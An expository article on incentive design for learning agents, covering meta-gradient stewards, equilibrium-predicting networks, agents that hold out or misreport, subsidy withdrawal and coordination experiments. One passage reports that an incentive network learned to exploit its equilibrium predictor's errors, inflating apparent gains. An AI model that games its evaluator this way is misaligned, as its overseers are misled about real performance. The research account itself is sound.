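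Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) shortened the calculation in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. Their steward calculates how its incentives change the agents' next learning step, then measures how well the updated agents behave. Calculating this "meta-gradient" requires knowing the agents' internal parameters and the direction in which they are learning. If these are private, the steward can train models that imitate the agents and use those instead.

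In one test, five agents are in a room. Three can leave and earn 10 each only if the other two pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each. The best a steward can do is pay each lever-puller just over 1, for a net total of about 26, and the meta-gradient steward learned to do this. A steward trained by ordinary reinforcement learning usually failed, because a payment changes behaviour only in later episodes, after the agents have learned from it. The steward's reward in the current episode therefore doesn't show whether the payment worked.

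A steward that looks one step ahead can still be too short-sighted. In a simulated economy, the meta-gradient steward set taxes to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. In one run, it first taxed skilled workers so heavily that incomes became nearly equal. Its score rose sharply because the workers hadn't yet responded. They then worked less, and productivity fell to its lowest point before the steward changed the taxes and the economy recovered. A real population would have had to live through that downturn. When all agents learned from scratch, the steward ended up with better results than both the US federal tax schedule and a steward trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

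Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train one network to predict the equilibrium of any two-player game with up to 16 actions per player, instead of modelling how the players learn. They then train a second network to change the payoffs so that the predicted equilibrium improves. Once trained, the second network can produce incentives for a new game almost immediately.

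A game can have many equilibria, so the first network selects the most random correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, agents follow recommendations that may depend on a shared random draw. The selection rule also allows equilibria in which agents could gain slightly by disobeying. If no such gain is allowed, the most random equilibrium in the stag hunt has both agents hunting 37% of the time, both gathering 26%, and one doing each the remaining 37%. Replicator learners would instead end up all hunting or all gathering, so a designer who relies on the network's prediction could misjudge which of the two a population will reach.

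The second network also learned to exploit the first one's errors. In a task where an employer offers contracts to two workers, the contracts appeared to raise the employer's average payoff by 0.25, and 79% of them appeared to leave the employer no worse off. When Thoma and colleagues calculated the equilibria exactly, these figures fell to 0.05 and 52%. With a looser definition of equilibrium, the gain in payoff fell less, from 0.33 to 0.20. They suggest that continuing to train the first network on the games the second one produces could reduce the problem.

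| Steward | Differentiates through | Simulates | Must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaguer and colleagues, first version | The agents' whole learning path | That path | The agents' learning rule |
| Balaguer and colleagues, second version | Nothing | Many learning paths with slightly different stewards | Agents it can restart many times |
| Yang and colleagues | One learning step | Play before and after that step | The agents' parameters, or good imitations |
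| Thoma and colleagues | A network that predicts equilibria | No learning | The payoffs and a reliable network |
| Huang and colleagues | Nothing | Every candidate rule, or the likeliest one | A list that includes the true rule |

### Agents who know that someone is steering them

An agent that expects a larger subsidy may hold out for it. Suppose a steward spends ten rounds testing whether an agent is slow to learn. It offers the agent 2.5 per round for hunting, while the agent's partner gathers throughout. If the agent keeps gathering, the steward raises the offer to 4 for the next 40 rounds. An agent that hunts from the start earns 50 × 2.5 = 125, while one that gathers during the test and then hunts earns 10 × 2 + 40 × 4 = 180.

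Holding out adds only 5 to this agent's regret, because the test offer was barely better than gathering. Averaged over a long run, that regret shrinks towards zero, so the agent still counts as a no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues' payment method can tolerate such a short delay because it averages over many rounds. It also works if the agents coordinate, as long as each one's regret stays low.

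The avaricious agents of Huang and colleagues resemble hold-outs, but they don't plan. They slow down in response to the current payment alone, so they are still Markovian, and the steward's list of possible agents included them. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that waits because it remembers earlier increases or knows how many rounds remain, since such an agent doesn't fit the model.

A persistent lie is harder to deal with than a delay. For example, a steward might study an agent in a prisoner's dilemma where the agent's partner cooperates and defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating. The steward promises payments that average 3 across the two actions. With an honest agent, the promises settle at 3.5 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, and the agent earns 5.5 either way. An agent that acts as if defecting were worth 2 more than cooperating moves the promises to 4 and 2.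 It then earns 6 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, and because it does each about half the time, it also averages 5.5. The lie does not reduce its earnings, but afterwards the steward believes it must pay this agent more than 2 per round to cooperate, when just over 1 would have been enough.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this agent, because its regret is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 per round. But as with the agent that gathered now and then to keep its bonus high, that regret includes earnings it could never have collected. The steward's willingness to pay limits how much the agent can lie, because an agent that exaggerates too much may get no offer.

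The household in the electricity example can also gain by distorting its responses. If it behaves during random trials as though its ideal were 7 units, the steward will set a rate of 2 instead of 3. In ordinary rounds the household then uses 6 units, which leaves it 0.5 better off than using 5 at the correct rate. Each false response in a trial leaves it 0.5 worse off, but trials become rarer, so its gains soon exceed its losses. The method of Vasileiou and colleagues wouldn't detect the lie, because the steward updates its estimates only from trials. A steward could catch this particular lie by noticing that the household keeps using 6 units when the estimates predict 5. The proof that the estimates become accurate doesn't cover a consistent lie, because it assumes errors that average out to zero.

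A steward has to assume something about how agents behave. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* reports a result by Scheid and colleagues that, without any such assumption, the steward's total loss must grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss never disappears. Mild assumptions are enough to make the average loss shrink, such as that agents choose whichever action has given them the best results so far. Trained stewards have no such guarantee, and a strategy that worked on simulated learners may fail against agents who anticipate it.

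A steward can reduce agents' incentive to resist by making its offers depend less on each agent's behaviour. If it announces a fixed payment and a fixed end date, agents can't raise the payment by holding out, although the steward may pay more than necessary. In a large population, it can set one rate for everyone based on the average response. If one of 1,000 households distorted its response, the average would shift by only a thousandth of that distortion, and the household would still bear the full loss from responding falsely. This protection is weaker for software agents, because a company that runs the same program for all 1,000 households could distort every response at once.

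## Withdrawing support and checking that the change lasts

A steward can end support once the target equilibrium would sustain itself, but stopping slightly too early can waste everything spent so far. Suppose a steward pays replicator learners 3 for each hunt, starting when 5% of them hunt. The table compares stopping the payments when 60% of learners hunt with stopping at 75%.

| Share hunting when payments stop | Spent per head | Hunting's advantage without the payment | What happens next |
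|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.32 | −0.20 | Hunting falls to 1% in 4.6 units of time |
| 75% | 1.78 | +0.25 | Hunting rises to 99% in 5.1 units of time |

To tell these cases apart, the steward has to check whether the share of hunters is above the threshold of two thirds, and by how much. Watching how fast hunting spreads under the subsidy doesn't help, because it spreads slightly faster at 60% than at 75%.

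### How large the margin should be

A steward usually has to estimate the share of hunters from a sample. If 75 out of 100 sampled members hunt, the true share could plausibly be from 66.5% to 83.5%, and the bottom of that range is just below the threshold. A sample of 400 with the same share of hunters narrows the range to 71–79%.

Newcomers who haven't yet learned to hunt lower the share of hunters. A population with 75% hunters can take in gatherers equal to an eighth of its size before the share falls to the two-thirds threshold. Steady turnover also raises the threshold. If gatherers replace 5% of the members per unit of time, hunting spreads only if its share starts above about 73%, and it then levels off at 94%. If they replace more than about 8%, hunting dies out from any starting share.

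Mistakes matter most in small groups. In a group of 20 with 15 hunters, two hunters who gather by mistake reduce the share of hunters to 65%, which is below the threshold. In a population of 2,000 with the same initial share, 167 hunters would have to make that mistake at once for the share to fall below the threshold. Agents that explore a lot need a larger margin in groups of any size, because exploration raises the threshold.

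The steward should therefore continue the subsidy until the lowest plausible share of hunters is above the highest plausible threshold. With 5% turnover and a sample of 400, this means waiting until about 77% of the sample hunts. The extra cost is small compared with the gain from hunting. Continuing the subsidy of 3 while the share of hunters rises from two thirds to 75% costs 0.28 per head, and continuing until it reaches 90% costs 1.06.

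A rule based on the share of hunters leaves the end date open, so the steward should also announce a final date to reduce what members gain by holding out.

### People who faced the same game after different histories

Laboratory experiments show that people's behaviour in a game can depend on the conditions they faced earlier. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, had 128 students play 60 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student chose high or low effort, and the group succeeded only if all four chose high effort, as in a four-player stag hunt.

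At a cost of 0.5 per unit of effort, each member got $3.00 if all four chose high effort. A member who chose high effort lost $1.50 if anyone else chose low effort. Anyone who chose low effort got $0.75, whatever the others did. High effort was therefore worthwhile only for a member who thought it more likely than not that the other three would all choose it. If the three chose independently, this would require each of them to choose high effort at least 79% of the time.

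For 16 groups, Romero gradually raised the cost from −0.05 to 1.05 and then lowered it. The other 16 groups faced the reverse sequence. Whatever the others did, high effort paid more at the lowest cost and low effort paid more at the highest. Each group played three rounds at a cost of 0.5 as the cost rose and three as it fell.

| Costs before reaching 0.5 | Rounds | Share of group results with high effort |
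|---|---|---|
| Low | 16–18 | 85% |
| Low, then high | 45–47 | 56% |
| High | 19–21 | 13% |
| High, then low | 45–47 | 69% |

Temporarily cutting the cost raised the success rate from 13% to 69% in the same groups, and temporarily raising the cost lowered it from 85% to 56% in other groups. No group played at a constant cost of 0.5, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain why the other groups got worse. The evidence that these changes last is limited, because the cost stayed at 0.5 for only three rounds before changing again.

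When the cost had just come down from its peak, groups that had succeeded early on reached high effort 56% of the time, compared with 13% for groups that had started at the high cost. This also conflicts with a simple model in which only the current equilibrium matters, because every group should then do equally badly. Many players in the groups with early success had never given up. At a cost of 0.99, 42 of the 64 still chose high effort, although they stood to gain less than five cents and could lose more than four dollars.

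### What survives when a bonus ends

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested a temporary bonus on "firms" of four employees. In each of 30 rounds, every employee chose between 0 and 40 hours of effort in steps of ten, and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the firm),

where *B* was the bonus rate. For the first ten rounds *B* was 6. Four employees who all chose 40 then got 240 each, compared with 200 if they all chose 0, but anyone who chose 40 while a colleague chose 0 got nothing. By round 10, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

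Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms and left it at 6 in the rest. Of the 48 firms with a higher bonus, 33 had a higher minimum effort in round 20 than in round 10. The firms whose bonus stayed at 6 showed no such improvement, so the pause and the new announcement can't explain the change.

Larger bonuses did no better than small ones. Among firms stuck at zero in round 10, 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14 had all four employees choosing 40 by round 20, compared with 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper argue that the bonus increase served mainly as a signal for everyone to change at once. They also tried to reproduce the results with a learning model based on experience-weighted attraction, in which some simulated employees looked one round ahead. The simulated employees' effort fell back after one round, while people's effort kept rising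 because those who hadn't reacted at first followed those who had. A steward of people may therefore need a smaller payment than the learning models predict, as long as everyone knows about it.

In the final ten rounds, the bonus fell from 14 to 10 in some firms and back to 6 in others. After the partial cut, average minimum effort rose. After the full cut, it fell sharply but stayed above its original level. Eight of the ten firms with the full cut had a minimum effort above zero when the higher bonus ended. Minimum effort then held steady in two of these firms, dropped and then recovered in two, and settled at a lower level in four. The abstract of Brandts and Cooper's published article describes the effect of cuts on behaviour as "little", which fits the partial cut much better than the full one.

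In the four firms where effort declined, one or more employees reduced their effort in the first round after the cut, and others copied them in the next. In the two where it recovered, the others kept their effort up and the employees who had reduced theirs raised it again. Two firms are limited evidence, but they suggest that a steward should watch most closely in the first few rounds after support ends, and perhaps ask some members to commit to the target during that time.

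A longer history of failure made recovery only slightly harder. When Brandts and Cooper waited 20 rounds instead of 10 before raising the bonus to 14, effort ended up somewhat lower, but the difference was statistically significant only under the less cautious of their two methods.

In a later, less encouraging experiment, Hamman, Rick and Weber (2025; first published in 2007) gave groups flat rewards or penalties that depended on the whole group's result (*Solving coordination failure with "all-or-none" group-level incentives*). Coordination improved while the incentives were in place, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome afterwards. Hysteresis does occur in people, but a steward can't assume it will preserve a gain in any particular group.

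### Slow drift back to gathering

A population that has settled on hunting can still switch to gathering after an unlucky run of mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied populations whose members usually choose the action with the highest payoff but occasionally make a mistake. When mistakes are rare enough, such a population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is gathering in the stag hunt.

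The two equilibria differ in how many mistakes it takes to leave them. A population of 100 switches from hunting to gathering if 34 members gather by mistake at the same time, but switching back takes 67 members hunting by mistake. If each mistake has a small probability *ε*, the first switch has a probability of roughly *ε*³⁴ and the second *ε*⁶⁷, leaving aside the number of ways each can happen. Both become rarer as *ε* shrinks, but the second does so much faster.

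The waiting time determines how much this matters to a steward. Suppose each member reconsiders in every round, knowing the share of hunters in the previous round, and picks the action with the lower payoff 5% of the time.

| Members | Mistakes that end hunting | Mistakes that end gathering | Average time until hunting ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | About 970 rounds |
| 20 | 7 | 14 | About 29,000 rounds |
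| 50 | 17 | 34 | About 6.5 billion rounds |
| 100 | 34 | 67 | About 8 × 10¹⁸ rounds |

Ten members who play once a day would stop hunting after less than three years on average and would need about 12 million rounds to start again by chance, so their steward should plan to intervene again. With 100 members, the wait is too long to matter in practice, so the long-run prediction is of little use.

The wait is much shorter if mistakes are common or happen together. At a mistake rate of 20%, a population of 100 would lose hunting after about 1,400 rounds on average. This calculation assumes independent mistakes, but if 34 of the 100 members run the same software, one faulty update could make them all gather at once.

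A large population is also less protected if its members interact only with their neighbours. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's finding that the wait can be extremely long, and later work showing that it can be shorter when the population moves mainly between states that are close together. Suppose the members of a stag hunt stand in a circle and each plays only with the two beside it. Hunting is a member's best choice only if both neighbours hunt. If two adjacent members gather by mistake, each has a gathering neighbour and so keeps gathering. The members on either side of them then switch, and gathering spreads around the circle, however large it is.

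The prediction also depends on mistakes being equally likely at both equilibria. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, a population can end up at any of its stable states in the long run. In the group of ten, hunting would last longer than gathering if members made mistakes 5% of the time while gathering and less than about 0.4% of the time while hunting. People who are doing well may experiment less, but a steward would have to measure this.

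### Changing how agents judge risk

A designer who can retrain some of the agents may be able to make hunting the long-run outcome without changing the payoffs or the chance of a mistake. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, worked out how many agents the designer must change and by how much. In their stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each, a lone hunter gets 0 while the gatherer gets 3, and two gatherers get 2 each, so the threshold is again two thirds.

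An agent with risk parameter *β* values an uncertain payoff *Z* at

(1/*β*) ln(average of e^(*βZ*)).

As *β* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A positive *β* gives extra weight to high payoffs, and a negative *β* gives extra weight to low ones. When 10% of the population hunts, hunting earns 0.4 on average and gathering earns 2.1. But an agent with a *β* of 2 values hunting at about 2.85 and gathering at about 2.25, so it hunts. It prefers hunting whenever more than about 2% of the population hunts.

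If the agents start out neutral towards risk, the designer must change more than a third of them, which means at least 34 in a population of 100. Once three agents hunt by mistake, all 34 changed agents want to hunt. The other 66 join in when 67 agents hunt, so 33 of them must hunt by mistake before the whole population does. It still takes 34 mistakes to move the population away from full hunting. If the designer changed only 33 agents, it would take 34 mistakes to move the population in either direction.

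The change must also be strong enough. When just over a third of the agents are changed, those agents must be willing to hunt once a third of the population does, which requires a *β* above about 0.57. If the designer changes nearly everyone, a *β* of about 0.28 is enough, but a lower *β* won't work however many agents are changed. A stronger change can't make up for changing too few agents. The designer could also add new agents with a *β* of 2, but would need at least 51 of them for a population of 100.

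Changing too small a share of agents can make matters worse. With a *β* of 2 and between about 4% and 33% of agents changed, the changed agents in a large population hunt in the long run while the others gather. At 30%, the average payoff in Mohammadi and colleagues' game is 1.97, less than the 2 that everyone gets by gathering.

In the stag hunt used throughout, where two hunters get 5 each and a gatherer paired with a hunter gets 4, the same split would raise the average payoff to 2.27. But the agents that the designer had made less cautious would get only 1.5 each, while the others would get 2.6. Anyone looking only at the average would miss the loss to the less cautious agents, or to the people they act for.

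Mohammadi and colleagues don't guarantee how long the shift takes. Changing 34 agents in a population of 100 lowers the number of mistakes needed to reach hunting from 67 to 33, but the number needed to leave it stays at 34, so an established population of hunters gets no extra protection against a first slip into gathering. Waiting for 33 mistakes could still take far too long, so a steward who starts with gatherers would still have to push the population into hunting. If the steward changed 67 agents instead, those agents alone would keep hunting above two thirds even if the others slipped into gathering, and the others would then return to hunting unaided.

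### Judging a claim of success

A claim that a temporary subsidy permanently moved a platform's users to a better equilibrium first needs a comparison group that received no subsidy over the same period. Each population counts as one observation, however many members it has, because the members influence one another. If each population had an even chance of improving by itself, then a quarter of the time one subsidized population would improve and one comparison population would not, even if the subsidy had no effect. Brandts and Cooper kept the bonus unchanged for ten firms during the second block of rounds, so their evidence for the initial improvement is stronger than a before-and-after report.

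The platform must then measure behaviour more than once after all payments have stopped. An early check could miss a decline, because a stag-hunt population left at 66% hunters takes about 1.4 units of time to fall to 65%, though it falls to 50% after about 4.6 units. Testing under a reduced subsidy is not enough. With a payment of 0.5 per hunt, the threshold is 50%, so the share of hunters in a population at 60% would keep rising until the payment ended.

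A small test disturbance can show how far the population is from the threshold. If 95% of members hunt, the platform could pay some of them to gather until the share hunting drops to 85%, then stop paying. Under replicator dynamics, the share should return to 94% in about 1.5 units of time. A much slower recovery would suggest that the threshold is higher than expected or that members now learn more slowly. The test should keep the share well above the estimated threshold and preferably involve a separate group, since a mistake could undo the whole change. The test also hurts hunters, since each one paired with a paid gatherer loses 5 in that round.

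The total cost should include the payments, the payoffs lost to mismatches, the monitoring and any second push, and the platform should compare it with what a cheaper intervention would have achieved. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, a firm earned 100 plus (60 − 4*B*) times the lowest number of hours any employee chose, where *B* was the bonus. When everyone chose 40 hours, the firm earned 260 per round at a bonus of 14 and 1,220 at a bonus of 8. At the larger bonus, the firm still earned more than the 100 it got with effort at zero, but it gave up most of the possible profit without improving coordination.

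Finally, the platform should report who lost during the interim phase, by person or group. An employee who responded to the higher bonus by choosing 40 while a colleague stayed at 0 got nothing in that round, instead of the 200 available for making no effort. Employees who moved first made the later gains possible, but in firms that relapsed or never improved, they may not have earned back what they lost. A steward could guarantee them at least their old payoff until the others follow, and should include the cost of doing so in the total.
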